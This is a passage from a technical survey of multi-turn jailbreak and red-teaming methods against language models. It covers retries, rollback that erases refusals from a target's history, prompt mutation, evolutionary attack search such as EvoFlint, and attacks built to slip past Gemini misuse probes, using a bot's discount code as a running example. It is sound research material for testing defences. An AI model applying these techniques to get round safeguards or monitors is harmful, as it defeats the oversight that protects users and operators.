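When each behaviour is tried more than once, the expected number that succeed at least once is always lower if success rates vary between behaviours than if every behaviour has the same average rate. This is because more of the extra tries go to behaviours that have already succeeded or never will.

A real target's chance of failing varies widely between conversations. Song and colleagues replayed the human conversations from Li and colleagues' set against Llama-3.1-8B, using Llama Guard as the judge. 48.8% succeeded on one try and 77.5% within ten. If every conversation had the same 48.8% chance, ten tries would have broken 99.9% of them. Retries therefore help much less than a calculation based on equal chances suggests, but they still added almost 29 points. That is more than *AutoAdv*'s whole reported gain from conversation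 on the same target, though the prompts and judges differ.

The round-by-round results in the financial study allow a rough check of whether retries alone could explain its findings. If each prompt has a fixed chance of success per round, the prompts most likely to succeed will tend to do so early, and the success rate among the remaining prompts should stay level or fall in later rounds. For Olmo, that rate falls from 46% in round 2 to 36%, 31% and 30% in the next three rounds, as plain retries would produce. For Qwen3-30B, it rises from 14% in round 2 to 21% in round 3, then falls to 16% and 15%. The rise suggests that the attacker was improving or that the conversation was helping, although it could partly be noise. The rate rises in round 3 for four of the nine targets and falls for the other five, so the check doesn't settle whether retries explain the results.

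Retries also explain less of a multi-turn attack's success when the early turns don't ask for anything harmful. An attack like Crescendo opens with harmless messages, so a five-turn conversation may contain only one or two real attempts. Comparing it with five direct requests counts the preparatory turns as attempts. That is fair if the tester cares about how many messages an attack needs, but it is a poor measure of how persuasive the final message was.

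### Independent restarts in the Gemini experiments

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared an adaptive attacker with plain repetition and found that repetition worked better. They report the experiment in an appendix to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations to detect misuse. To test them, the team needed attacks that could get a harmful request past the probe and still obtain a harmful answer from the model.

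The attacker ran 20 times on each of 100 requests for help with cyberattacks, with up to ten turns per run. After each turn, it received feedback on whether its message had passed the monitor and whether the model had given a harmful answer, and it used this history to write its next message.

For the comparison, Kramár and colleagues counted how many of the 20 runs succeeded on the first turn. If $M$ of them did, then starting again from scratch $T$ times should succeed at least once with probability

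$$1-\left(1-\frac{M}{20}\right)^T$$

They calculated this separately for each request and added up the results, which avoids the mistake of applying one average rate to every request. Restarts beat the adaptive attacker at every number of turns above one.

The calculation probably understates how well restarts work. A request that succeeds once in 50 tries will usually fail in all 20 runs, and the formula then gives it a zero chance of success. On average, such errors lower the score for restarts.

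The team then optimized the attacker's instructions with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by having language models rewrite them repeatedly. The single-turn success rate rose from 20% to 26%, but restarts still outperformed the adaptive attacker. The adaptive attacker did better only when it could also see three random successful and failed attacks from other runs, and then by a negligible margin. Kramár and colleagues settled on single-turn attacks for their main results.

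The Gemini experiment probably didn't test conversations, so its result is not good evidence that they don't help. In the appendix, the researchers say that the attacker receives its own history, but they never say that the target does. They modelled the method on PAIR, where the target gets each prompt without the earlier ones. The "turns" are therefore most likely rounds in which the attacker rewrites its prompt.

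On that reading, this attacker either learned nothing useful from its failures or gained less from them than it would have from starting over. One possible reason is that an attacker shown its failed attempt keeps refining the same bad idea, whereas a restart may produce a different one. The result is a strong reason not to assume that feedback must help. But it provides almost no evidence about targets that remember the conversation, and it covers only one attacker, one family of models and one kind of harm.

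### What happens when the turns change

*SoK* comes closer to testing the effect of context, because it compares a gradual conversation with repeated requests of about the same length. In the direct condition, the attacker makes the harmful request outright. In the persistent condition, it slightly rewords the request after each refusal. In the gradual condition, a version of the Foot-In-The-Door attack, it starts with safe, related topics and works up to the request.

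| Target | Direct request | Persistent requests | Gradual conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

The gradual approach gained at least 39 points, while persistence gained at most six. This is the best evidence here that a conversation does more than provide extra tries.

Persistence is a weak baseline, though. The rewording was minor, and the retries appear to have taken place inside one conversation, so the target's context included its earlier refusal of the same request. That may well have made another refusal more likely. *SoK* does not report a test using separate conversations and properly varied prompts, which would have been fairer.

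Another experiment in *SoK* kept the number of turns fixed and changed their order. The attacker asked a series of preparatory questions, each rated for how malicious it was, and finished with a request from AdvBench. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the questions became steadily more malicious, compared with 46% when they were all mild and 48% when they were in random order. On the older Vicuna-7B, it succeeded 96% of the time with either steadily more malicious questions or only mild ones, but only 24% of the time with questions in random order.

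The steady rise was best or tied for best on all seven targets. Every condition had the same number of turns, so the number of attempts does not easily explain these differences. The earlier turns evidently affected the answer to the final request, at least on these fairly old models.

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested whether attacks that had already worked would still work with less history. They took the attacker's messages from a successful conversation, deleted the earliest ones, and sent the rest to the target in a new conversation. The target wrote new replies. For an attack with $j$ messages, they looked for the smallest number $k$ of final messages that recovered the original score, within a small tolerance, and reported the ratio $k/j$.

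For two-message attacks, the ratio can only be 0.5 or 1. The average was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail, which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, so about 54% and 64% of their successful two-message attacks, respectively, worked with the final message alone. For longer attacks, the average ratio was between 0.5 and 0.6. In a larger run with X-Teaming, 111 successful five-message attacks had an average ratio of 0.51, so they needed about two and a half messages on average.

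So more than half of the successful two-turn attacks did not need their first turn, and crediting all of them to conversation would overcount the failures that depend on it. But the longer attacks usually needed some of their earlier turns, which is hard to explain if turns are only retries.

The method probably makes attacks look somewhat shorter than they are. Wei and colleagues replay an attack at several lengths and accept the shortest that works, so a lucky success with one message counts as proof that one message is enough. They acknowledge that repeated replays would give more reliable estimates. They also point out that recovering an attack is different from discovering it. The attacker may have needed four replies from the target to think of the fifth message, even if the fifth message works alone.

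### Folding a conversation into one prompt

Ha and colleagues' method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), removes the turns but keeps all the attacker's messages. It drops the model's replies from each of the 537 human conversations and combines the attacker's messages into one structured prompt that asks for answers in order.

One study rewrote multi-turn attack conversations as single prompts, using three layouts, and tested them on four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. The single prompts had success rates between 70.6% and 95.9%, up to 17.5 percentage points higher than the original conversations, and used less than half as many tokens on average.

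This comparison also has a retry problem, this time favoring the single prompts. For each conversation, the M2S score takes the best result from three layouts, while the original conversation gets one run. If each layout worked 60% of the time and the results were independent, at least one of the three would succeed 94% of the time. The results are certainly not independent, because the layouts share the same content, but taking the best of three still gives M2S an advantage. Replaying the original conversations may also have made them less effective, because their human authors wrote each message in response to another model's answer, and the new target may have answered differently.

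Even allowing for this, a large share of the human attacks evidently worked without the back-and-forth. The target did not need to make a small concession first and then build on it. For these attacks, the order and content of the messages seem to matter more than whether the target receives them one at a time.

The folded prompts in M2S, however, still contain most of the conversation's context, with the preparatory questions in the same order before the harmful one, so M2S doesn't show that context is unimportant. It also doesn't show that a tester could have found these prompts without conversations, since each began as a conversation that a skilled person had already used successfully. A team could discover attacks through conversation and keep some of them as single prompts, which take less compute to run, but it would have to check which ones still work after conversion.

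### A comparison that would isolate context

Moving a test from single prompts to conversations usually gives the attacker access to the target's replies and also adds the earlier turns to the target's context. A good experiment would vary these two factors separately, using the same attacker model throughout.

| | Target does not see earlier turns | Target sees earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker does not see replies** | Independent restarts | Conversation scripted in advance |
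| **Attacker sees replies** | Rewriting, as in PAIR | Adaptive conversation |

Kramár and colleagues most likely compared the two cells on the left. The difference between the columns shows the effect of context, and the bottom row matters most because both attackers there get the same feedback. The attacker in the bottom-left cell must be told that the target doesn't see earlier messages. Otherwise it will write messages such as "and the second one?", which make no sense on their own, and the conversation will do better merely because those messages were wasted.

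Both columns should get the same number of queries. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which tests both kinds of attack, does roughly this by allowing conversations five turns and PAIR five queries. But equal queries are not equal cost, because a conversation usually sends its whole history again with every message. Suppose each message is 100 tokens and each reply is 300. Over five turns, the target reads 4,500 tokens and writes 1,500, which makes 6,000 in total. A separate prompt and its reply use 400, so the same tokens would pay for 15 separate tries. A comparison with equal queries favours the conversation and one with equal tokens favours the restarts, so the experiment should report both. (Providers often charge less for repeated text, which would narrow the difference in price.)

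The comparison must also use the same behaviours and the same judge for conversations and repeated single prompts, and the judge must see comparable evidence from both. If a target gives away a harmful procedure in pieces, the judge will miss it unless it reads the whole conversation. In that case, it should also read all the replies to the separate prompts together, since an attacker could combine those too.

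Finally, the results should show which behaviours each method broke, because two methods with the same ASR may find different failures. Suppose 100 separate prompts fail to get the discount code from the garden centre's bot. The true success rate could still be about 3% per prompt, which would give five tries about a 14% chance of success. If 8 out of 20 five-turn conversations, also totalling 100 messages, then get the code, luck is an unlikely explanation. The conversations have probably found a failure that separate prompts would have kept missing.

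## What must a framework add to run a stateful attack?

A framework built for single prompts needs only one call and one verdict per probe. To hold a conversation, it has to make a series of calls, store each result, and decide what to do next after every reply. Most of the extra code is bookkeeping, but this bookkeeping can affect the ASR about as much as the choice of attack.

### From one call to a loop

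Zhang and colleagues divide a conversational attack into five parts: strategy, prompt writing, prompt revision, evaluation and flow control. The version here folds the first three into one and gives the attacker its own record, separate from the conversation that the target sees. If $t$ counts the messages sent so far, each pass through the loop has four steps:

$$q_t\sim G(x,S_{t-1}),\qquad r_t=\mathcal{M}(q_t\mid H_{t-1}),\qquad e_t=E(r_t,x),\qquad a_t=C(e_t,S_{t-1})$$

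The attacker $G$ writes a message $q_t$ using the behaviour $x$ and its record $S_{t-1}$. The target $\mathcal{M}$ replies with $r_t$, given the history $H_{t-1}$. The evaluator $E$ turns the reply into a signal $e_t$, such as "refused" or a score from 1 to 5, and the controller $C$ picks an action $a_t$. That action determines which history the target will see next:

$$H_t=\begin{cases}H_{t-1}+(q_t,r_t) & \text{advance or stop}\\ H_{t-1} & \text{retry}\\ H_k,\ k<t-1 & \text{roll back}\\ \varnothing & \text{restart}\end{cases}$$

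A retry discards only the latest exchange, a rollback returns to the history as it stood after message $k$, and a restart clears the whole history. In every case, the attacker can still add $(q_t,r_t,e_t,a_t)$ to its own record each time.

Suppose an attacker model tries to get the discount code from the garden centre's bot:

| $t$ | Message and reply | Signal | Action | Target's history $H_t$ | Attacker's record $S_t$ |
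|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether staff get a discount; the bot confirms it | No code yet | Advance | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Asks how staff claim it; the bot mentions a code | No code yet | Advance | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Asks for the code; the bot declines | Refusal | Retry | 1, 2 | 1 to 3, including the refusal |
| 4 | Asks what sort of word it is; the bot answers that it is a flower | Partial | Advance | 1, 2, 4 | 1 to 4 |
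| 5 | Asks for a sample staff receipt; the bot prints one with MARIGOLD on it | Success | Stop | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1 to 5 |

The framework sent five messages, but the finished conversation has only four turns. A log of only that conversation would omit the refusal and undercount the messages the attacker sent.

### Who keeps the history

The retry in the table works only if the framework can remove an exchange from the target's history. This is easy with many model APIs, because the client holds the history. Anthropic's Messages API, for example, normally keeps nothing between requests, so the client sends the whole conversation every time. The framework can delete a refusal by leaving it out of the next request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that developers can also insert "synthetic" earlier replies.

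The garden centre's website holds the conversation and accepts only the customer's newest message. Unless the site lets customers edit earlier messages, one who gets a refusal must continue with it in the history or open a new chat. A test that removes the refusal and retries therefore models an attacker with direct API access, and it may overstate what a customer could achieve.

Promptfoo, the testing tool that NVISO used, supports both arrangements. Its Hydra strategy uses an attacker model that branches after refusals. By default, Hydra resends the full conversation and can backtrack up to ten times. If the target holds the session, Hydra sends only the newest message and can't backtrack, according to Promptfoo's *Hydra Multi-turn Strategy*. Because the attacker can backtrack in only one of the two modes, their scores aren't comparable.

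Some servers that hold the history still allow branching. OpenAI lets a developer continue from an earlier response by giving its ID, and saves responses for 30 days by default. Anthropic's equivalent, still in beta, drops a conversation five minutes after the last request, so a human tester who pauses longer than that could lose it.

A less obvious problem is that mixing the two methods can duplicate earlier turns. In its *Experiment Report* (2026), the shopping-app company Fetch Rewards describes resending the full history while also passing the ID of the previous response. The server did not remove the duplicates, so the model processed earlier turns more than once and used 2.3 times as many input tokens over five turns. The attack still runs, but on a conversation that no real user would have. Resending only the visible text can also alter the history, because reasoning models return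 encrypted reasoning along with the answer. OpenAI tells developers who manage the history themselves to send that reasoning back too.

### Keeping runs apart

Every run needs its own session. Otherwise the second test might start with the first test's conversation already in the target's history, including any messages the attacker used to prepare the attack. Promptfoo's *Session Management* describes a built-in function that generates a unique ID for each test case.

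The attacker's record can also carry over between runs, sometimes on purpose. Hydra shares successful tactics across a whole scan, so later tests benefit from earlier ones. This makes sense when the goal is to find as many failures as possible, but the results then depend on the order of the tests, and a calculation that treats the runs as independent will be wrong.

Caching replies, which avoids paying for the same request twice, can produce misleading results within a single run. If the framework rolls back and resends an identical message to check whether a refusal was due to chance, a simple cache would return the saved refusal and make the target look perfectly consistent. Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, now gives each branch its own cache entries, according to release notes from Meridian Labs, which publishes the tool's documentation.

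### State outside the transcript

The target may not read the whole history, and it may depend on things that the history doesn't contain. A more accurate formula for its reply is

$$r_t=\mathcal{M}\big(q_t\mid \phi(H_{t-1}),\,Z_{t-1}\big)$$

where $\phi$ is whatever the server does to shorten a long conversation and $Z$ is everything stored elsewhere, such as files, databases and saved memories.

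Long conversations may have to be shortened because models can read only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes replacing older messages with a summary, and developers can also clear old tool results by rule. OpenAI has a similar feature that carries the earlier state forward in an encrypted item that people can't read. Shortening can remove the groundwork that a long attack laid in its first few turns. If the garden centre's bot no longer has the exchange about tills, the request for a sample receipt lacks context and probably fails. The tester might then credit the bot's safety training when the shortening caused the failure.

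Tools are the main source of outside state. In Petri, a model called the auditor plays the user and also makes up the results of the target's tool calls, so no real code runs. The auditor can roll the conversation back to any earlier message. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, only the auditor keeps what it learned on the abandoned branch. Rolling back is easy when tool results are invented because there is nothing outside the conversation to undo. But Petri also lets testers connect real tools, such as a live database, and rolling back the transcript does not reverse what the target did with them. The framework can't recall an email the target has sent, but if the target has deleted a record or changed a file, the framework has to restore the database or files to the same point as the conversation.

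Simulated tools also require a believable scenario. Dish, an add-on for Petri, tests complete agent programs such as Claude Code in a sandbox, using the program's own instructions and tool definitions but simulating the tool results. These programs automatically add details such as the working directory and the date to the conversation. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that these details can contradict the auditor's scenario, so Dish has the auditor rewrite them before the target receives them.

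Persistent memory survives a restart. If the garden centre's bot saves notes about each customer, a note from Monday's test that "this customer works on the tills" could still be there on Tuesday. A new session ID won't help if the note is tied to the customer's account. The framework needs a fresh account or an empty memory for each run, unless it is testing whether a planted note affects later conversations.

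### Scripts and live attackers

The loop above is closed. An open-loop attack skips most of it and follows a script written by a person or by a model, such as the one trained in *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

Fixed scripts take far fewer model calls than closed-loop attacks. A five-turn script needs five calls to the target and one to the judge at the end. A closed-loop attack of the same length calls the attacker, the target and the evaluator on every turn, for a total of fifteen calls before any retries. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, includes both kinds of attack, and Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* notes that the fixed scripts don't need an attacker model.

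Live attackers are usually more realistic than scripted ones because a script can't respond to anything unexpected. If the bot asks which branch the customer works at, a scripted attacker ignores the question and sends its next line. Live attackers can also get stuck on clarifying questions, so Promptfoo has an optional feature that answers them. It is off by default because it adds model calls, but Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy* suggests turning it on if the target often asks such questions.

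Reacting to replies can also hurt the attack. Feng and colleagues argue that a few polite deflections can lead a live attacker away from its goal, so an attempt to obtain hacking instructions ends in a harmless discussion of the ethics of hacking. A script written in advance around the original goal won't drift this way. They also argue that planning without replies shrinks the search because the attacker doesn't have to learn a response to everything the target might write.

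A script is easier to repeat because every target receives the same messages. The target's replies can still differ from run to run, and each reply becomes part of the history for the next turn. With a live attacker, the attacker's messages can change too, which makes logging much more important. For the garden centre, it would make sense to run scripts every Monday and use a live attacker before larger changes to the bot.

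### Does control of the history help the attacker?

*AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) describes a system built on Petri that separates the attack method from control of the conversation. Each method runs as a service that proposes and scores messages. An auditor model decides whether to keep an exchange, remove it or try another branch. The paper uses three existing attacks: Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, which builds its questions around people or roles connected with the harmful topic.

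They tested 200 HarmBench behaviours on one fairly small target, Llama-3.1-8B, with up to seven turns and three retries per turn. The table gives the ASR over behaviours:

| Set-up | Crescendo | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier implementation | 87.5% (PyRIT) | 46.5% | 65.0% |
| AJAR, text only | 91.0% | 51.0% | 76.0% |
| AJAR with tools | 78.0% | 56.0% | 55.5% |

Crescendo used a different success prompt for its judge, so the columns don't show which attack is best.

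Dou and Yang attribute most of X-Teaming's gain in AJAR to rollback, which removes failed messages from the target's conversation history. The original version tries out messages and keeps the best ones, but leaves the failures in the history. The AJAR version succeeded on 47 behaviours that the original missed, and missed 25 on which the original succeeded. Of the 47, 36 involved at least one rollback before the success, and most were in categories where models tend to refuse early, such as chemical weapons and cybercrime.

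This is decent evidence that AJAR beats the original, though weaker than the $p<0.001$ that Dou and Yang report. If chance alone decided which version won each of those 72 behaviours, a split at least as uneven as 47 to 25 would occur about 1% of the time. The evidence that rollback caused the improvement is weaker still, because AJAR also adds an auditor model, DeepSeek V3.2, which makes decisions throughout the conversation. The 36 cases would be more informative alongside the number of rollbacks in failed runs. Petri now has a setting that disables rollback, as Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents, so the effect could be tested by running AJAR with and without it. AJAR's gain over PyRIT, with 22 behaviours won and 15 lost, is small enough to be due to chance.

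The tool results are mixed but lean towards fewer successes. When the target had tools, Crescendo lost 37 successes and gained 11, and X-Teaming lost 64 and gained 23. Both drops are too large to be luck. ActorAttack gained 42 and lost 32, a difference that chance would produce about 30% of the time, so it isn't clear that tools helped any attack. Dou and Yang think that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming depend on. An 8-billion-parameter model may also use tools poorly and give worse answers of every kind, including harmful ones. Testing a larger target would help to separate these explanations.

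### What the attacker should keep after a refusal

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether the attacker should keep a refusal that has been removed from the target's history. Its attacker, R³, works from a short summary instead of the transcript. After each reply, an evaluator scores from 0 to 100 how much harmful content the target revealed. If the score isn't higher than the best so far, the framework removes the exchange from the target's history, but another model updates the attacker's summary with the attempt and the reason it failed. After ten such retries, the framework accepts every turn.

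An ablation study removed the parts one at a time to find out which one matters. The attack success rate (ASR) counts a behaviour as broken if any of five runs succeeded, and each variant in the ablation had the same number of queries per run.

| Variant | Failed turns removed from target's history? | Attacker knows why they failed? | ASR | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full R³ | Yes | Yes, in the summary | 51.1% | 6,092 |
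| Transcript plus reasons | Yes | Yes, as direct feedback | 48.3% | 6,277 |
| Transcript only | Yes | No | 36.1% | 7,570 |
| Summary, no removal | No | Yes, in the summary | 35.6% | 6,201 |

The middle two rows give the cleanest comparison. Both attackers read the transcript and remove failed turns, but only one receives the reasons for the failures, and it does 12 points better. Without those reasons, the attacker probably repeats much the same attempt. Removing failed turns also matters. The attacker in the last row received information about its failures but left them in the conversation, and it lost over 15 points. PAIR already combines failure information with removal in single-turn attacks.

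The summary itself seems to matter much less. The first two rows differ by 2.8 points, less than the 3.3 points that a single task can move the average, since these figures average two small experiments and one has only 15 tasks.

R³ also beat three existing attacks under the same limit of 20 queries per run. Within five runs, it broke GPT-4o on 42.2% of 90 HarmBench behaviours, compared with 15.6% for the best competitor. However, the competitors look suspiciously weak. Crescendo never exceeded 3.3% against Llama-3-8B in this comparison, but Dou and Yang's version reached 91% against the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different behaviours, judges and attacker models, and Novikova and colleagues' attackers dated from early 2024. R³'s lead over other attacks is therefore less convincing than the comparison among its own variants.

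The targets are also old, the newest being GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, so the size of the effect on current models is unknown. Novikova and colleagues leave a comparison with the same number of independent single prompts for later, a baseline that much of the work on conversations lacked.

R³'s controller keeps a turn only if it beats the best score so far, a rule that works poorly near the top of the scale. Runs that scored 80 or more without succeeding went on to succeed only 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for runs that peaked between 40 and 60. Once a reply has scored 90, almost nothing can beat it, so the framework discards nearly every new attempt until the retries run out. Novikova and colleagues suggest rejecting a turn only if its score falls back to the lowest range.

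R³ can erase a refusal because the client controls the history. A provider could defend against this by keeping its own record of refused exchanges and making it available to the model or a monitor. The garden centre's website already does part of this by holding the conversation itself.

### Failures in the test itself

Several faults in a stateful framework make a target look safer than it is. The most common is probably an attacker model that refuses to write attacks. The framework sends the refusal to the target as the next message, the target replies politely, and the judge finds nothing harmful. Suppose this happens in 20 of 100 runs and the attack succeeds in 30 of the others. The reported ASR will be 30%, but the rate among valid attacks is 37.5%. Refusal language in the attacker's messages identifies these runs, which the report should count separately. To avoid such refusals, Microsoft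 recommends an attacker model without content moderation. Petri's judge also scores the auditor's own performance, and the tool prints a warning if a run ends without a single successful reply from the target.

Drift is harder to spot because the target stops refusing and answers everything, even though the attack never succeeds. In some of R³'s failed runs, the attacker kept changing the subject and recorded the new topic in its summary as the promising direction, at the expense of the original goal. A tester can catch this by scoring both the attacker's messages and the target's replies for relevance to the original behaviour.

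Leaked state can raise or lower the score. The clearest symptom is a first reply that refers to something the attacker hasn't mentioned yet. A subtler one is an ASR that changes when the tests run in a different order. The garden centre could open every tenth session with a harmless question about what the customer asked earlier. If the bot mentions staff discounts, the sessions aren't separate.

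Cost shows up on the bill, usually later than it should. If each message has $u$ tokens and each reply has $v$, a conversation of $T$ turns makes the target read

$$uT+(u+v)\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens, because every turn includes all the earlier ones. At the message lengths in the earlier five-turn example, which came to 4,500 tokens, thirty turns (Petri's default limit) come to 177,000. That is 39 times as much reading for six times as many turns. Letting the server hold the history doesn't avoid this, since OpenAI bills the earlier tokens again on every turn anyway.

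## How does mutation produce new attacks, and what does learning add?

Retries and rollbacks help only if the attacker has something different to send next, and mutation can produce that new message. Some methods alter a message once and never check the result, while others use thousands of replies to decide what to change. The table orders the methods roughly by how much feedback they use.

| Method | What changes | What decides which version survives | What carries over |
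|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformation | Spelling, encoding or layout | Nothing | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | Wording or setting | At most, a check that the aim is the same | Nothing |
| Refinement | One prompt | The target's reply and a judge's score | Earlier attempts at the same behaviour |
| Adaptive selection | The pairing of a request with a technique | The judge's verdicts | A small model that predicts success |
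| Evolution with an archive | A population of prompts or plans | Their scores, and often how much they differ | The archive |
| Reinforcement learning | The attacker model itself | A reward | The trained attacker |
| Coding agent | The program that generates attacks | A combined score | The accepted program and the agent's notes |

### Changing one prompt at a time

A fixed transformation applies the same rule to every probe, such as encoding or translating it. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a red-teaming agent that can use more than 450 of these rules. They are easy to repeat, but a rule that works on one model may fail completely on another. In *EvoFlint*, Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested FlipAttack, which reverses the text of a request, on HarmBench's 159 standard test behaviours. It succeeded on 62.9% of them with GPT-4o and on none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also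 never succeeded on Qwen2.5-3B in tests by Feng and colleagues, probably because a model that small can't read reversed text. A failed transformation is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

Paraphrasing needs a language model but still no feedback from the target, so a tester can save the paraphrases and send them to every target. Golchin and Wetter's rewrites showed how effective one well-designed paraphrase can be. If a paraphrase fails, though, the method doesn't use the refusal to improve the next one.

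PAIR and TAP do use it. PAIR makes one revision at a time, while TAP writes several at each step and drops the unpromising ones. Both work less well on newer models. In *Not All Turns Matter*, PAIR succeeded on 35% of the 159 behaviours with Llama-3.1-8B but 3% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Qiao and colleagues reported success rates for TAP of 51.6% on GPT-4o, 8.8% on GPT-5.4 and 3.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

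These methods also start from scratch for each behaviour. If PAIR discovers that the garden centre's bot trusts anyone who mentions the tills, it has to rediscover this when it moves on to getting the bot to invent refund policies.

### Learning which combinations work

WildTeaming, the method behind *WildTeaming at Scale*, includes about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics, which form about 672 million possible pairs. It picks pairs at random, and an attacker model writes a prompt from each. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random choice with a small neural network that predicts how likely a pair is to succeed.

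On each attempt, the system draws 500 random pairs. The network scores each pair by sampling from its range of plausible success rates, so a pair whose success rate is uncertain sometimes scores highest. The system tries the highest-scoring pair and trains the network on the judge's verdict. It excludes pairs that have already succeeded, so the network has to generalize to similar ones. This kind of learner is called a contextual bandit.

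Zymet and colleagues ran one version that leaned towards exploring and another that leaned towards exploiting what it had learned. These are the results for 10,000 attempts each on Llama-3-70B:

| | Random pairs | Exploring learner | Exploiting learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among the successes | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity of successful attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

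This comparison gives unusually clear evidence of what learning adds, because all three methods used the same material and made the same number of attempts. The exploiting learner had five times as many successes as random choice but covered only 22% more requests. The exploring learner had far fewer successes but covered 53% more. A team that wanted to find as many different failures as possible would pick the wrong learner if it compared them by the number of successful attempts.

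Some of the gain also comes from choosing easier requests, which a tester with a fixed list of behaviours can't do. Zymet and colleagues used a fixed list, HarmBench's 400 text behaviours, and elicited 93.4% of them from Llama-3-70B, but they allowed up to 150 attempts per behaviour.

### Keeping an archive

Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, stores its prompts in a grid whose two axes might be the kind of harm and the style of attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the loop that updates this grid. The system picks a stored prompt and, separately, a target cell. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, and a judge model compares the new prompt's effectiveness with that of the prompt already there. The system keeps the more effective prompt in the cell.

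At the garden centre, mutation might turn a role-play that obtains the discount code into a role-play about refunds, and later into a refund request from a supposed manager. A new prompt only has to beat the one in its own cell, so a mediocre attack in a new style is kept and can be mutated into a better one. This approach, called quality-diversity search, comes from an older algorithm, MAP-Elites.

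The designer has to choose the axes beforehand, and these axes may not correspond to different weaknesses. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) uses strategy, encoding and prompt length, so long and short versions of the same trick could fill two cells.

Evolutionary attacks can also work on AI agents. *NAAMSE* (2026) mutates prompts against agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and reports failures that one-shot methods missed. Its score also accounts for harmless requests, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything.

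### EvoFlint step by step

EvoFlint, which Qiao and colleagues at Reinforce Labs published in September 2026, evolves plans for whole conversations. A plan is a series of phases, each with an aim and a number of turns. A plan for the garden centre might have two turns on what working in the shop is like, three on the customer's first day at the tills and two on a sale that needs the code. The attacker model improvises the wording, so a program can replace the middle phase without breaking the rest, which makes plans easier to alter than finished scripts.

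The first plans come from a language model that knows published attacks such as Crescendo. Each generation then goes through these steps:

1. **Make new plans.** There are four operators. Targeted mutation (35% of new plans) reads the full transcripts of a plan's conversations, looks for what went wrong and revises the plan. Unconstrained mutation (35%) varies a plan without looking at its results. Crossover (20%) combines phases from two plans, and genesis (10%) writes a plan from scratch.
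2. **Try them.** The attacker model holds three conversations per plan, with up to ten turns each, and gives up after three refusals in a row. A judge scores every reply for severity.
3. **Compute fitness.** One number, $f_{\mathrm{asr}}$, is the share of the conversations that end in a violation. The other, $f_{\mathrm{peak}}$, is the highest severity in any turn of any of them.
4. **Decide what to keep.** The archive has one compartment per kind of harm, and a new plan has to be effective or unusual compared with the plans already there.
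5. **Write down lessons.** A model reads the generation's conversations and extracts one to three observations about the target, which later feed into new plans. The system drops observations that improvement didn't follow.

The peak score lets the search use partial progress from failed plans. A plan that obtained a hint about an orange flower before the bot shut the conversation down has $f_{\mathrm{asr}}=0$ but still ranks above a plan that met only refusals. The scoring of lessons looks less reliable, because results tend to improve from one generation to the next anyway, and a useless observation can get credit for progress that came from selection.

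Step 4 needs more detail. For a plan $s$, let $e(s)$ be its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of its written description, and let $N_k(s)$ be the $k$ nearest plans in the compartment. Its novelty is the average distance to them:

$$\mathrm{nov}(s)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(s)}\lVert e(s)-e(j)\rVert$$

The system also ranks the plan against the same neighbours on the two fitness numbers. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on both numbers and better on at least one. A plan has rank 1 if no neighbour dominates it. The system keeps a candidate unless an existing plan dominates it in the same sense on novelty and local rank.

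Here is an invented case for the discount code, with $k=2$:

| Plan | $f_{\mathrm{asr}}$ | $f_{\mathrm{peak}}$ | Novelty | Local rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: new employee | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1 |
| B: new employee who lost a note | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2 |
| C: new employee with a checklist | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 3 |
| D: till supplier | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 3 |
| Candidate E: crossword setter | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3 |
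| Candidate F: new employee on the phone | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 3 |

Candidate F worked in two of three conversations, but it is nearly a copy of A and B. Plan D has the same local rank and much higher novelty, so it dominates F, and F is not added. Candidate E never got the code, but it is more novel than every existing plan, so none can dominate it and it is added.

Under this rule, the most unusual candidate always enters the archive, however badly it performs, so the number of plans in the archive isn't the number of working attacks. Against GPT-4o, the search made 450 candidates (15 for each of six kinds of harm in each of five generations) and ended with 39 plans. No compartment reached its limit of 15, so the system probably never had to discard a plan.

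### What EvoFlint found

Qiao and colleagues tested EvoFlint on the 159 behaviours and compared it with earlier attacks. The figures are the ASR over behaviours:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 51.6% | (different model) | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| Crescendo | 53.5% | (different model) | 13.2% | 11.3% |
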